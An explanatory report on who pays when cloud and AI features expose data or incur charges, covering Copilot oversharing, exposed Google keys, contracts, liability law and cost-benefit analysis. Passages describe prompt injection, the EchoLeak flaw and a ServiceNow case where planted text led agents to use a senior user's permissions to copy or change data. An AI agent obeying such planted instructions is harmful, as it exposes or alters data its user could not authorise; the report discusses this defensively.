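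The DTA also found a less clear-cut case, in which some agencies had labelled their documents but Copilot did not recognise the labels. These agencies used Janusseal, a labelling product from another company, and interviewees feared that staff could see information they had no permission to see. Microsoft replied that this was a third-party labelling issue and not a security issue, that Copilot had a built-in safeguard against it, and that a more permanent fix was coming.

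Participants in the Australian trial were unsure who should be accountable for such mistakes. The DTA suggests that if an employee unknowingly puts sensitive data from Copilot into a public document, the accountable person could be whoever stored the data badly, whoever wrote the document or whoever reviewed it. All of these people work for the customer. Microsoft may be missing from the list only because the discussion was about public servants' duties.

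Neither the Australian nor the British trial shows how often exposure happens. The DTA reports instances of exposure but doesn't say how many. The Government Digital Service warned that Copilot might highlight files that users shouldn't be able to open, but its trial was about productivity and did not measure how often this happened.

The security vendors that publish figures on oversharing all sell products to address it. Syskit surveyed 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. Poireault reports that 41% said their organisations left SharePoint sites open to all staff without restrictions, and 33% had files shared with "Everyone". Some sites should be open to all staff, such as one that holds the holiday calendar, so these figures overstate harmful oversharing.

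Syskit also found that 83% of those surveyed said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, but only 4% could produce a complete access report for an auditor within an hour, and 55% would need a day or longer. A firm that needs a day to find out who can open its files will struggle to notice that one permission is wrong. Syskit says 39% had confirmed a security incident linked to misconfiguration or excessive access in the past two years. The figure covers all such incidents in Microsoft 365, whether or not AI played a part.

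According to Petri, Concentric AI, another security vendor, says that 16% of the average Microsoft 365 customer's business-critical data is overshared. Syskit's figures are shares of organisations rather than of data, so the two sets of figures cannot be used to confirm each other.

*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by CoreView, which sells Microsoft 365 management tools. Two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled a Copilot deployment for fear of exposing confidential data. If that is even roughly right, many buyers knew about the risk, and a firm that went ahead without any review will find it harder to claim that nobody could have known.

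Few direct accounts of leaks are public. Bargury of Zenity told John that his company had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had it, but he named no customers and gave no count. Firms rarely have a reason to announce that an employee read a salary file, so the lack of named cases is weak evidence of how many leaks there have been.

### When the permission had already changed

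Microsoft's defence works only if the user's permission is current and the customer has no other rule against the AI using the data. In two incidents, one of these conditions did not hold.

The first incident involved GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers keep code in public or private collections called repositories. The assistant was the public Copilot chatbot, which draws on Microsoft's Bing search engine, not the workplace product. Lasso (2025), which sells AI security tools, announced that Copilot could return material from Lasso's own private repository. TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025) explains that Lasso had briefly made the repository public by mistake before setting it to private. Visitors to its GitHub page then got a "page not found" error, but Bing had saved a copy while the repository was public, and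 Copilot could still use it.

Lasso then listed repositories that had been public at some point in 2024 but had since been deleted or made private. It found data from more than 20,000 of them still available through Copilot, affecting over 16,000 organisations. The data included more than 300 private tokens, keys and other secrets. Lasso had named Amazon among the affected companies, but Amazon told TechCrunch that it was not affected. Lasso removed its references to Amazon's cloud business on legal advice but stood by the research.

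According to Lasso, Microsoft rated the problem "low severity" when it received the report in November 2024 and called the caching behaviour "acceptable". TechCrunch reports that Bing stopped linking to its saved copies in December, while Lasso says Microsoft restricted public access to them in January 2025. Lasso says Copilot could still reach the data after it no longer appeared in ordinary web searches.

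The owners had made a mistake. Anybody could have copied the code while it was public, and the only safe response to a published key is to replace it. But the owners had since corrected the misconfiguration by making the repository private, and most of their later protection came from that change. When Copilot answered questions about the code, Microsoft was still relying on the old permission, preserved in a copy that the owners could not delete by changing the setting on GitHub.

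In the second incident, a fault let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* dates its discovery to 21 January 2026. The fault affected messages that users had written themselves, in their Drafts and Sent Items folders. Microsoft told ITPro that it "did not provide anyone access to information they weren’t already authorized to see".

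That appears to be true, and it limits the harm. A manager who gets a summary of their own email learns nothing new. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that the folders presumably held whole threads, including messages from other people, but the user would normally have received those too.

The statement doesn't address the customers' complaint, though. These customers had made two decisions, one about which people could read an email and another about whether Copilot could process it. A law firm might let its lawyers read a client's messages but have promised the client not to process them with AI tools. Microsoft respected the first decision but not the second. It conceded that the behaviour "did not meet our intended Copilot experience" and corrected it with an update to its own systems.

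### Agents that act on what they find

The argument from existing permissions is harder to apply when an assistant can act as well as search. Employees use judgement when they do things like edit customer records or email outsiders, but an agent with the same permissions may do them because it is following instructions in text it has read. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email, document or form, and the AI treats them as a request from its user. Microsoft patched one such flaw in Copilot, known as EchoLeak, which could have let an attacker extract data through a message that Copilot read.

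A simpler problem arises when an agent works with somebody else's permissions. Poireault reports that 9% of organisations in Syskit's survey let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it. If a finance director sets up such an agent and shares it with a department, a junior employee may get answers drawn from the director's files. The agent has respected existing permissions, but they are the director's, not the employee's. Only 22% of the organisations had a formal policy on what agents may access, though 91% were confident that they could see which agents were active and what they could reach.

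ServiceNow's dispute with a security researcher shows how a vendor's defaults can create this kind of exposure. ServiceNow sells a platform that large organisations use to handle IT requests, staff queries and similar work, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents. In November 2025 Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security tools for business software, reported that the default settings placed new agents in the same team and let them discover one another, so an agent with a harmless job could pass work to a more powerful one. Costello showed that a user with few rights could plant text in a record and lead agents working for a more senior user to copy or change data. The agents used the senior user's permissions, so the platform's access checks did not stop them.

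ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to make the settings clearer. Costello agreed that the behaviour came from the default configuration, not a bug in the AI. The two sides mainly disagree about whether customers should have to discover and change these settings. AppOmni recommended that customers require human approval for powerful agents, put agents with different duties in separate teams and monitor what the agents do.

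The risky combination came from ServiceNow's product as delivered. Unlike the payroll clerk, a customer that accepted the defaults had not made an old mistake for the AI to uncover. ServiceNow is right that cooperation between agents is useful, and that customers choose which agents to deploy and what powers to give them. But a safer default would also have protected customers whose administrators don't read the documentation, however clear it is.

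Lovable's AI may write the weak setting itself. Lovable is a Swedish company whose service builds web applications from plain-language descriptions, so its customers need not know how to program. Many of these applications store their data with Supabase, a database provider. The visitor's browser contacts the database directly, using a key that anyone can read in the page and that Supabase intends to be public. Row-level security protects the data with database rules about which records each visitor may read or change. If those rules are missing or too loose, anyone may be able to use the key to access everyone's records.

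In spring 2025 Matt Palmer, an employee of Lovable's competitor Replit, examined 1,645 applications made with Lovable. He found that 170 of them, about 10%, exposed data in this way, including users' names, email addresses and financial information. Replit had an interest in the result, but others can easily check for missing database rules.

Lovable added a security scan in April 2025, but Palmer objected that it checked only whether access rules existed, not whether they worked. The company said publicly that its applications were more secure than a few months earlier, but admitted that it was not yet where it wanted to be. Lovable nonetheless disputes the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the government's public catalogue of software flaws, which records its argument that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in its own application.

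A professional developer who used Lovable to save time could reasonably accept that responsibility, since a developer would know to check the database rules. It is a lot to ask of a shop owner who chose Lovable because it required no programming. That owner may never have heard of row-level security, and did not write the rules or decide to leave them out. Most visitors who typed their details into the shop's form would not even have known that Lovable was involved.

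## Does the shared responsibility model decide who pays?

Vendors often answer complaints about bills and leaks by citing the shared responsibility model, as Google did with the Mexican developers who owed $82,000. The model divides security tasks, but it doesn't decide who bears a loss. That depends on the contract and the laws that limit it. Standard contracts leave most losses with the customer, but they contain some promises by the vendor, and courts can refuse to enforce some terms.

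### Which tasks move to the vendor

A firm that runs its own computers has to secure all of them. If it rents from a cloud vendor, the vendor takes over some of the work, and how much depends on what the firm rents. It can rent infrastructure (computing power and storage on which it installs its own software), a platform (a ready-made environment for running applications it has written), or finished software such as Microsoft 365.

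AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says it is responsible for security "of" the cloud and customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud. Under its *Shared Responsibility Model*, a customer who rents a virtual server must update the operating system, look after the applications and configure the firewall. A customer who stores files in Amazon S3 leaves the operating system to AWS but still has to classify the data and set the permissions.

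Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* and Google Cloud divide the work in much the same way, except that Google treats two of the platform tasks as shared.

| Task | Rented infrastructure | Platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and computers | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Operating system | Customer | Vendor | Vendor |
| Applications | Customer | Customer (partly shared at Google) | Vendor |
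| Accounts and access | Customer | Customer (shared at Google) | Customer |
| Data | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Staff laptops and phones | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The last three rows hardly change no matter how much the vendor runs. Overshared files and unrestricted keys are access problems, so the model nearly always assigns them to the customer.

### Microsoft's version for AI

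Microsoft has published a separate version of the shared responsibility model for AI, with three layers. The platform layer is the AI model and the computers that run it. The application layer is the software around the AI model, which takes a user's question, adds relevant material and displays the answer. The usage layer covers how people use the application, including their accounts, access and handling of data. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for it. For Copilot, Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* makes Microsoft responsible for the whole application layer and leaves access management, data classification and staff training to the customer. In another guide, Microsoft also expects the customer to secure any data the service generates, which would include Copilot's answers.

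If the assistant in the payroll example were Copilot, the sharing setting would belong to the usage layer, which is the firm's responsibility. But Microsoft says the application layer, which Microsoft runs, may include a semantic index, the kind Copilot uses to search by meaning. Assigning each task to whoever performs it works well when a single task fails, such as when a vendor forgets to patch a server. It helps much less when the harm comes from a combination, such as the firm's sharing setting and Microsoft's index.

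Microsoft is also inconsistent about who must guard against the hidden instructions used in prompt injection. In its general guidance, it makes customers accountable for reducing this risk, but in its AI overview it takes responsibility for Copilot's safety systems. Customers can train their staff and limit what an agent may do, but they could not have repaired EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that Microsoft patched itself.

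### Google's "shared fate"

Google Cloud argues that the shared responsibility model "stops short of helping cloud customers achieve better security ...", partly because customers have to understand every service they use and the settings for each one. Google offers "shared fate" as an improvement. It recommends settings and publishes blueprints, ready-made configurations that already apply its security advice. It has also worked with the insurers Munich Re and Allianz on a Risk Protection Program, still in preview, in which customers can share data about their security with an insurer and get a quote for cyber insurance.

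Google offers less than the name "shared fate" implies. It undertakes to help customers avoid losses but doesn't agree to bear them, and a customer who wants cover for a breach has to get it from an insurer. The blueprints mostly help customers who are building something new. A shop that made a Maps API key in 2021 had no reason to look for a blueprint, and Google had left the key unrestricted by default, which falls far short of the "baseline secure configuration" that Google now says customers need from their providers.

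Customers could still cite this page in an argument with Google, because Google acknowledges there that cloud products change constantly and that keeping up "can seem overwhelming".

### When a setting changes its meaning

All these versions assume that a setting has a known effect. The customer chooses the setting, the vendor runs the service, and each can check its own work. None of these versions makes anyone responsible for acting when the vendor changes what an existing setting does.

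At least two rules could fill this gap. One would require the vendor to preserve a setting's old effect, so that a key made for Maps would work only for Maps until its owner decided otherwise. Another would require customers to recheck their old settings whenever they adopt a new service. The published models are closer to the second. AWS says a customer's responsibilities depend on the services it selects, and Lúcio selected Gemini when he enabled it for his tyre-sorting tool. On that view, enabling Gemini made him responsible for reviewing a key he had made four years earlier for something else.

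Google tells customers to reassess their risks constantly as their businesses and markets change. It is reasonable to ask that of a bank with a security department, but a tyre shop can only be expected to do it if someone tells the shop about its key. Google doesn't list a matching task for itself, such as warning customers when a new product gives their old keys more power.

### How the contract differs from the model

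The shared responsibility model is an explanation that vendors publish. A court or arbitrator would apply the contract, which covers some of the same ground. The 1 June 2026 version of AWS's customer agreement makes customers "responsible for properly configuring and using the Services" (AWS, 2026). Microsoft says that its Product Terms, which form part of its contracts, set out a similar division for Copilot. But who pays when something goes wrong depends on more specific clauses, because agreeing to configure a service properly does not mean agreeing to pay for every problem with it.

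The Google clauses discussed here come from a version of its online terms written before October 2025. That month, according to Google Cloud, Google added its Workspace office suite to the same agreement and changed several clauses to cover it, including the one on liability.

**Keys and unauthorised charges.** AWS makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, even if they didn't authorise it, unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement. Google Cloud makes its customers responsible for any use of their accounts and for the security of their passwords, "including any keys for Google APIs". Google Cloud (2026) used almost identical wording in terms it filed with the UK government's digital marketplace.

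Read literally, Google's clause covers even a key like Danan's, which he had published on Google's guidance. A customer could argue that the clause covers only keys that are supposed to be secret, since nobody can keep a published key secret. California law governs Google's standard US contract, and if the usual methods of interpretation leave a term unclear, California courts read it against the party that caused the uncertainty. Google could reply that its customers also agree not to rely on statements outside the contract. That reply has some force, though using Google's documentation to interpret "keys" is different from suing Google over a false statement. There is no known lawsuit over these bills, so the argument remains untested.

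The payment terms make it harder for customers to withhold payment during a dispute. AWS customers must pay without deducting anything they believe AWS owes them. Google's customers must dispute a bill before it is due. If Google decides that it made a billing error, it gives any refund as credit for its services, which is of little use to a small firm that wants to leave. Google may suspend an account immediately if it suspects unauthorised access, but the contract does not require it to, however unusual the spending looks.

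**New features.** AWS and Google both reserve the right to change their services. AWS promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a material function that a customer is using. Google makes the same promise, and also promises 12 months' notice before it significantly changes a customer-facing API in a way that is incompatible with existing software.

These promises protect customers from losing something they depend on, but not from an old setting that starts to allow more than it did. When Google began to accept map keys for Gemini, the maps kept working, so the change was not backwards-incompatible in the ordinary sense and probably required no notice. A customer might argue that giving published keys access to paid AI was not a "commercially reasonable" update, the standard Google sets for itself. The phrase is vague enough that a court could agree, but Google could also use it to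 defend almost any useful product.

AWS gives at least 30 days' notice before raising the fees for an existing service, but fees for a new feature usually apply as soon as AWS posts them on its website. A customer therefore gets more warning of a small price rise than of a new feature that can add its own charges.

AWS provides its services "as is" and disclaims any warranty that customers' content will be secure. Google disclaims the usual implied warranties, including fitness for a particular use. However, AWS promises "reasonable and appropriate measures designed to help you secure Your Content", and Google agrees to maintain technical, organisational and physical protections for customer data.

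A customer whose files leaked through an AI feature would probably rely first on these promises. The customer would have to show that the vendor's measures fell short, not just that data leaked. Because the promises are about data, they are of little help to a customer whose only loss is a large bill.

### What a customer could recover

AWS limits its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the services that gave rise to the claim. Suppose a firm pays AWS $24,000 a year for those services, and a leak costs it $500,000. Even if the firm proves that AWS broke the agreement, it could recover at most $24,000 and would bear the other $476,000 itself.

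The firm might not recover that much, because both vendors exclude some kinds of loss. Suppose the $500,000 consists of $300,000 in lost sales, $80,000 for the value of a leaked design, and $120,000 for lawyers and for notifying the people whose data leaked. AWS excludes lost revenue and the value of the customer's content, so the firm could claim only the $120,000. AWS also excludes "indirect" and "consequential" losses, and lawyers often disagree about whether these include the cost of notifying people. The firm could recover up to the cap if that cost counts as a direct loss, but might recover nothing if it doesn't.

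The cap can also be lower than the firm's total spending, because AWS counts only the fees for the services at fault. If the firm spent $22,800 on storage and $1,200 on an AI service, and only the AI service caused the leak, the cap would be $1,200.

Google also caps its liability at 12 months' fees, but its cap for free services is $5,000. A shop that pays Google $44 a month has paid $528 over a year, so Google's liability to that shop could be capped at about a tenth of the limit for a free service.

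Neither vendor caps what the customer owes for using its services. The Mexican team usually spent about $180 a month, or $2,160 a year. At that rate, it could have claimed at most about a year's spending in damages from Google, which billed it $82,314. A customer in this position does better to argue that it never owed the charges than to accept them and claim damages, because the cap would not limit a successful challenge to the bill. However, the account clause makes that challenge difficult.

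There is a reasonable case for a cap. If the firm with the $500,000 loss had a 1% chance of that loss each year, full cover would cost the vendor an average of $5,000 a year, more than a fifth of the fee. The vendor would have to raise its prices or turn away customers with valuable data. It can't easily identify those customers, but each customer has a better idea of what its own data is worth and can buy insurance to match.

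But a low cap also weakens the vendor's reason to be careful. A mistake that costs this customer $500,000 costs the vendor at most $24,000 under the contract. The vendor still won't ignore the risk, because it has a reputation to protect and a mistake can affect many customers at once, but the contract adds little to those motives.

### When the law overrides these terms

Courts don't enforce every limit on liability. Both contracts make exceptions for liability that the law doesn't allow the parties to limit, and what that includes depends on the country.

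Gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness, is the exception most likely to matter here. In its terms for small Australian businesses, AWS defines it as requiring "a wilful and significant disregard of an obvious and material risk". For EU customers who contract with its European company, AWS agrees that neither the liability cap nor the exclusion of certain losses applies to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Its general terms don't include this exception.

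American customers have to rely on state law. California doesn't let a party contract out of liability for deliberate wrongs, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) the state's Supreme Court held that this rule also bars caps on damages for wilful injury. The parties can still limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the same court refused to let a release protect the operator of a recreation programme from claims of gross negligence. That case followed the death of a child at a summer camp, and a judge might be less protective of a business that agreed to a cap on the damages it could recover.

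Customers would find it hard to prove that Google was grossly negligent over the old keys. Google's long delay in closing all of them helps the customers' case, but it blocked the exposed keys it knew about early on, which suggests that it did not simply disregard the risk.

Unfair-terms laws give the most protection to consumers, who are people acting outside their trade or profession. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms and the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 both protect consumers from terms that, contrary to good faith, create a significant imbalance between the parties. A hobbyist with a map on a personal website might qualify as a consumer, but a family tyre shop would not, even though it has no more power to negotiate with Google.

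Businesses get less help, and it varies:

- In the US, a court can refuse to enforce a term as unconscionable, which roughly means that one side had no real choice and the term is extremely one-sided. Businesses usually find this harder to prove than consumers do.
- In the UK, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets a business rely on its standard terms to limit liability for a breach only if the limit is reasonable. Courts consider each side's bargaining strength and, for a cap, whether the party relying on it had the resources or insurance to cover the loss. A small developer could make a decent case against a company as large as Google. The Act generally doesn't apply if foreign law governs the contract, unless somebody chose that law mainly to avoid it.
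- In the EU, the Data Act has covered some terms that one business imposes on another since 12 September 2025. It applies to terms about the use of data, and about liability for breaking obligations related to data. A business can't enforce such a term if it excludes liability for gross negligence. This could help a firm whose files leaked but probably not one with a bill for stolen computing.

The Data Act treats a term as imposed only if the customer tried to negotiate it and failed. A small developer who accepts Google's standard contract without trying to negotiate, knowing that nobody at Google would discuss it, may therefore lose the protection. Google added Data Act terms to its contracts on 9 September 2025, three days before these rules began to apply.

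Vendors can offer small businesses better contract terms when the law requires it, as in Australia. Google changed several clauses in November 2023 to comply with Australian law on unfair contract terms. AWS promises small Australian businesses at least 30 days' notice, by email or a similar method, before changing its agreement in a way that is materially worse for them. Elsewhere, AWS can usually change the agreement by posting a new version online, and it tells customers to check the site regularly.

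Large buyers can negotiate better terms without any of these laws. Google's online terms don't apply to customers who have signed a separate agreement for the same services. A bank spending millions can ask for a higher cap on liability for data breaches, a list of costs that count as direct losses, and advance notice of features that affect access. If the firm in the example had a cap of five times its annual fees, it could recover up to $120,000 instead of $24,000. But a firm that spends $24,000 a year is unlikely to get the chance to negotiate, and AWS refuses in advance to be bound by any terms a customer adds to an order.

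### People who never agreed to the contract

The colleague whose sick leave appeared in a chat answer has no contract with the vendor. Under the principle of privity, a contract generally gives rights and duties only to the parties who made it. The law makes exceptions for contracts meant to benefit someone else, but AWS and Google both rule these out in their terms, apart from a few rights for their own affiliates and staff.

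As a result, the colleague can't sue over the vendor's promise to protect the firm's data, and the vendor can't use the contract's cap against the colleague, who never accepted it. The colleague would need a claim that doesn't depend on the contract, such as negligence or a breach of data protection law. People whose data was stolen from customers of Snowflake, a cloud data company, have brought such claims against Snowflake.

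The contract can still leave the customer paying for a claim brought against the vendor. Suppose the firm's assistant ran under AWS's general terms, and the colleague won $60,000 from AWS. AWS requires its customers to indemnify it, meaning to cover its costs, for claims by outsiders over their use of its services. AWS could try to recover the $60,000 from the firm, and the cap wouldn't apply because AWS exempts indemnity payments.

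The indemnity that customers give Google is somewhat narrower. It covers claims arising from a customer's application, project or data, except to the extent that they arise from Google's own breach of the agreement. For AWS customers in the EU, the general indemnity excludes losses that AWS causes through gross negligence, but not through ordinary negligence. This seems hard to justify when the vendor's new feature was a large part of the cause.

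### What each side knows

The vendors' best argument for leaving access to the customer is that only the customer knows who should see its data. Microsoft can detect that 5,000 people have access to a spreadsheet, but it can't tell from the setting whether that is a mistake. ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility* notes that the provider can't fully see how securely a customer uses a tool. If vendors had to pay for every bad permission, they would have to inspect customers' files much more closely or override customers' choices, and many customers would object to either.

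The argument is much stronger for Copilot than for the map keys, because who should read a salary file depends on facts inside the firm, while Google decided whether a map key should open Gemini. ITPro notes that customers can't see a tool's underlying security. Only Google knew in advance which keys Gemini would accept, but neither the shared responsibility model nor Google's standard contract clearly required it to tell the keys' owners.

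## Who could prevent the loss at least cost?

Standard contracts leave most losses with the customer, including some that only the vendor could have foreseen. Economists who study accident law judge such an arrangement by how it affects people's behavior. They prefer the rule that minimizes the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them.

### A barge, a tug and a formula

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges moored outside it. Two men from a visiting tug adjusted the *Anna C*'s lines carelessly, and the barges broke loose. A tanker's propeller then made a hole in the *Anna C*. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to see the leak, and it sank. Its attendant had left the previous afternoon and had no good excuse for being away.

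In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit federal appeals court considered when a barge's owner should keep someone aboard. He said the answer depends on the probability (P) that the barge will break away, the loss (L) if it does, and the burden (B) of adequate precautions. Under this rule, which lawyers call the Hand formula, an owner who skips a precaution is liable if B is less than P times L.

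Hand applied it to the injured party. The companies responsible for the two men paid for all the collision damage, because an attendant could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking, because an attendant could have called for the pumps. A similar split might suit some stolen-key cases, with the vendor paying for letting the thief in and the customer paying for whatever a watchful customer would have stopped. The customer's share could be small, though, since the developer who revoked a key within minutes of an alert still faced $15,400 in charges.

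Hand also wrote that the risk varies "with the place and time". A storm or a crowded harbour makes an unattended barge more dangerous, so leaving it could be acceptable one day and careless the next, even if nothing on the barge had changed.

### What a launch does to the sum

Suppose a vendor has 10,000 customers, and 300 of them have the same latent misconfiguration. If somebody misuses it, the customer loses $50,000. Before the vendor adds its AI feature, each of the 300 runs a 0.1% risk of misuse in a year, so the expected loss is:

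300 × 0.1% × $50,000 = $15,000 a year.

The feature makes the setting worth attacking, and the risk rises to 10%:

300 × 10% × $50,000 = $1.5 million a year.

The vendor could block the old setting for $400,000 and prevent 90% of the loss. Before the AI feature launched, this would have saved $13,500 a year, so recovering the cost would have taken about 30 years. After launch, it saves $1.35 million a year, and the vendor would recover the cost in under four months.

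The launch also changes the calculation for a customer who knows about the setting and could fix it for $500. The fix prevents an expected loss of $50 a year before launch and $5,000 a year afterwards. By Hand's test, both the vendor and the customer could reasonably have left the setting alone before launch, but both should act afterwards. However, the vendor chooses the launch date, while the customer may not know that anything has changed.

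Hand's test helps a customer who is told it should have fixed the setting years ago, but only if the fix was a large burden compared with the old risk. Limiting a Google key to Maps took a few minutes, so some owners of unrestricted keys may have failed the test even before Gemini arrived.

### Block, audit or notify

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for putting losses on the party that could avoid them most cheaply, often called the least-cost avoider. To find that party, one has to compare the precautions each side could take. Three are available after the launch in this example:

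| Precaution | Cost | Loss prevented in a year | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor blocks the old setting | $400,000 | $1.35 million (90%) | $950,000 |
| All 10,000 customers audit their settings | $5 million | $1.2 million (80%) | −$3.8 million |
| Vendor notifies the 300, and 70% of them fix the setting | $155,000 | $1.05 million (70%) | $895,000 |

The notice itself costs $50,000, and the 210 customers who respond spend $500 each.

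An audit costs each customer $500, but 9,700 of them would find nothing. A customer who doesn't know whether it has the bad setting faces a 3% chance that it does, so its expected loss is only $150 a year and a $500 audit isn't worth buying, even after the launch. Once the vendor tells a customer that it is one of the 300, its expected loss is $5,000 and the audit is worth the money. A general warning to "review your settings" doesn't have this effect, because customers still don't know whether they have the bad setting.

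Blocking and notifying are both good value, and the choice between them depends on how many customers respond. If *r* is the share who fix the setting, the net gain from the notice is:

$1.35 million × *r* − $50,000.

The gain from the notice exceeds the $950,000 gain from blocking once about 74% of customers respond. A vendor may not know whether that many will. But the notice covers its cost if 12 of the 300 respond, so uncertainty about the response is a poor reason not to send it.

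Once the vendor has blocked the setting, also sending a notice would cost more than it saves. The block leaves only $150,000 of expected loss, and notifying all 300 customers would cost $155,000 to prevent $105,000 of it. A notice is most useful in the weeks or months before the block is ready, when customers are most exposed. Google had such a period between classifying the old-key problem as a bug in December 2025 and blocking all unrestricted keys the following June.

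### Attackers who search faster

The jump from 0.1% to 10% is invented for the example, and a real vendor would have to estimate its own figures. But there is good evidence that P is rising for old mistakes of every kind. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical adviser on computer security, said in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency found attackers using AI agents to work through known weaknesses faster, more thoroughly and at low cost. Attackers can now take minutes to find a forgotten key that "might once have gone unnoticed for years".

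The change was recent. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) had reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. The NCSC has not put a percentage on the risk to a typical organisation, so its statements support the direction of the change in the example but not its size.

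In the example, blocking pays for itself once the yearly risk of misuse, P, reaches about 3%. A customer who knows about the setting should fix it once P passes 1%. Faster attackers could push P past both thresholds without any new AI feature. The vendor could then fairly say that it had not caused the increase, but it would still be the only party that knew which 300 customers to write to, which matters more for preventing the loss than the cause does.

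The NCSC also said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, which seems to put the work back on customers. That work includes finding forgotten keys, which is the expensive part when a customer has to search without help.

### When both sides can take care

Calabresi's test can give the impression that one party should do all the work. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, also studies accidents that either side can make less likely, such as a collision between a driver and a cyclist. In his example an accident costs 100, and care costs the injurer 3 and the victim 2:

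| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Victim only | 2 | 12% | 12 | 14 |
| Injurer only | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| Both | 5 | 6% | 6 | 11 |

Total spending on care plus expected losses is lowest when both injurers and victims take care, but simple liability rules don't produce this result. If injurers never pay, they take no care. Victims still spend 2 on care because it lowers their expected loss by 3, and the total is 14. If injurers always pay in full, they take care but victims have no reason to, and the total is 13.

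A cloud contract that leaves unauthorised charges with the customer resembles the rule under which injurers never pay. In the worked example, the vendor would spend $400,000 on blocking and the customers would keep all of the $1.35 million saving, so the contract gives the vendor no reason to block. But if the vendor promises to refund every stolen-key bill, customers have less reason to protect their keys. Shavell notes that victims stay careful if compensation doesn't cover everything they lose, and a customer sure of a refund would still want to avoid an outage and weeks of dealing with support agents.

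In Shavell's model, both sides take care if injurers pay only when they were careless, or if they pay for every accident except those in which the victim was careless. Either rule requires a court to know what care would have cost each side and how well it would have worked. But courts can't observe every precaution. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror, and a vendor's equivalent might be whether anyone asked, before launch, which old keys the new service would accept. If a court can't find that out, a rule based on carelessness gives the vendor little reason to ask, whereas a vendor that pays for every loss has a reason to take even the precautions outsiders can't see.

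The affected person doesn't fit this two-sided model. Shavell compares some victims to someone whose basement floods when a water main bursts and who could have done almost nothing to prevent it. The colleague whose sick leave appeared in a chat answer was in that position. Neither the vendor nor the firm bears that colleague's loss unless the law makes them, so both will tend to ignore it when deciding what a precaution is worth.

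A vendor's notice complicates the question because it helps customers protect themselves with less effort. *A Neglected Interdependency in Liability Theory* analyses cases where an injurer's care changes the victim's cost of taking care in this way. Most standard results still hold, but the rule that injurers pay unless the victim was careless no longer works properly. The likely reason is that a vendor under this rule would consider its customers' losses but not the time they spend preventing them, so it would do too little to reduce that time.

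Customers can also make precautions easier for the vendor. If they delete keys they no longer need, the vendor will break less when it blocks an old key type. Dharmapala and Hoffmann (2005), in *Bilateral Accidents with Intrinsically Interdependent Costs of Precaution*, found that when each side's care changes the other's costs, none of the standard liability rules leads both to take the best level of care. That is a reason to require a specific step, such as a notice, rather than rely on the threat of damages to produce it.

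### False alarms and broken apps

The notice in the example is cheap because the vendor knows exactly which 300 settings are wrong, but often a vendor won't know this. Suppose it can narrow the list only to 3,000 customers, of whom 300 have a real problem. If 70% of the 3,000 spend $500 each on checking, the total cost is $1.1 million. The notice prevents $1.05 million of losses, so sending it is slightly worse than doing nothing.

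The Copilot case is closer to this version, because Microsoft can't tell which permissions are mistakes. Google could have identified old map keys by their traffic, with some false alarms but probably fewer than nine for every real problem.

Some customers use the old setting on purpose, and blocking it could break their applications. If that happens to 28 customers, at $2,000 each, the extra $56,000 is enough to make the notice cheaper than the block. Vendors often give this reason for delay, and it can be a good one. It is weaker when the vendor can block the setting by default and let the few customers who need it switch it back on, because those customers already know they need it and nobody has to search for them.

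A leaked design or medical record is a real loss whoever bears it, but a bill for stolen computing is partly a transfer from the customer to the vendor. If a $50,000 bill covers computing that cost the vendor $20,000 to supply, the real loss is $20,000, and the vendor gains the other $30,000 if the customer pays. With the lower figure, blocking still produces a net gain of $140,000, but the notice, at 70%, produces a larger gain of $265,000. A vendor that cancels the bill loses much less than a customer who pays it, which is an argument for refunds whoever was at fault.

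### Losses a customer can't bear

Expected-loss calculations count a 10% chance of losing $50,000 as equal to a certain loss of $5,000. That is reasonable for a large vendor with thousands of accounts. A family business may not survive losing $50,000, and its closure would also hurt its staff and customers. The threat of a larger bill won't make the business more careful, since it can't lose more than it has.

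The vendor can spread the risk much more widely. Divided among all 10,000 customers, the $1.5 million in losses comes to $150 each. If the vendor blocks the setting first, the $400,000 cost and the remaining $150,000 in losses come to $55 each. The vendor could add that $55 to its prices and use the money to cover the work and compensate the victims. Careful customers would then pay for careless ones, though $55 is a small price for protection against a $50,000 loss.

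Customers could buy insurance instead. An insurer that can't see their settings must charge them all about $150, plus its own costs, which gives them no reason to fix anything. An insurer that can see the settings would charge a customer with a misconfiguration about $5,000, so the customer would rather spend $500 on the fix. Google's Risk Protection Program for cloud customers could work this way.

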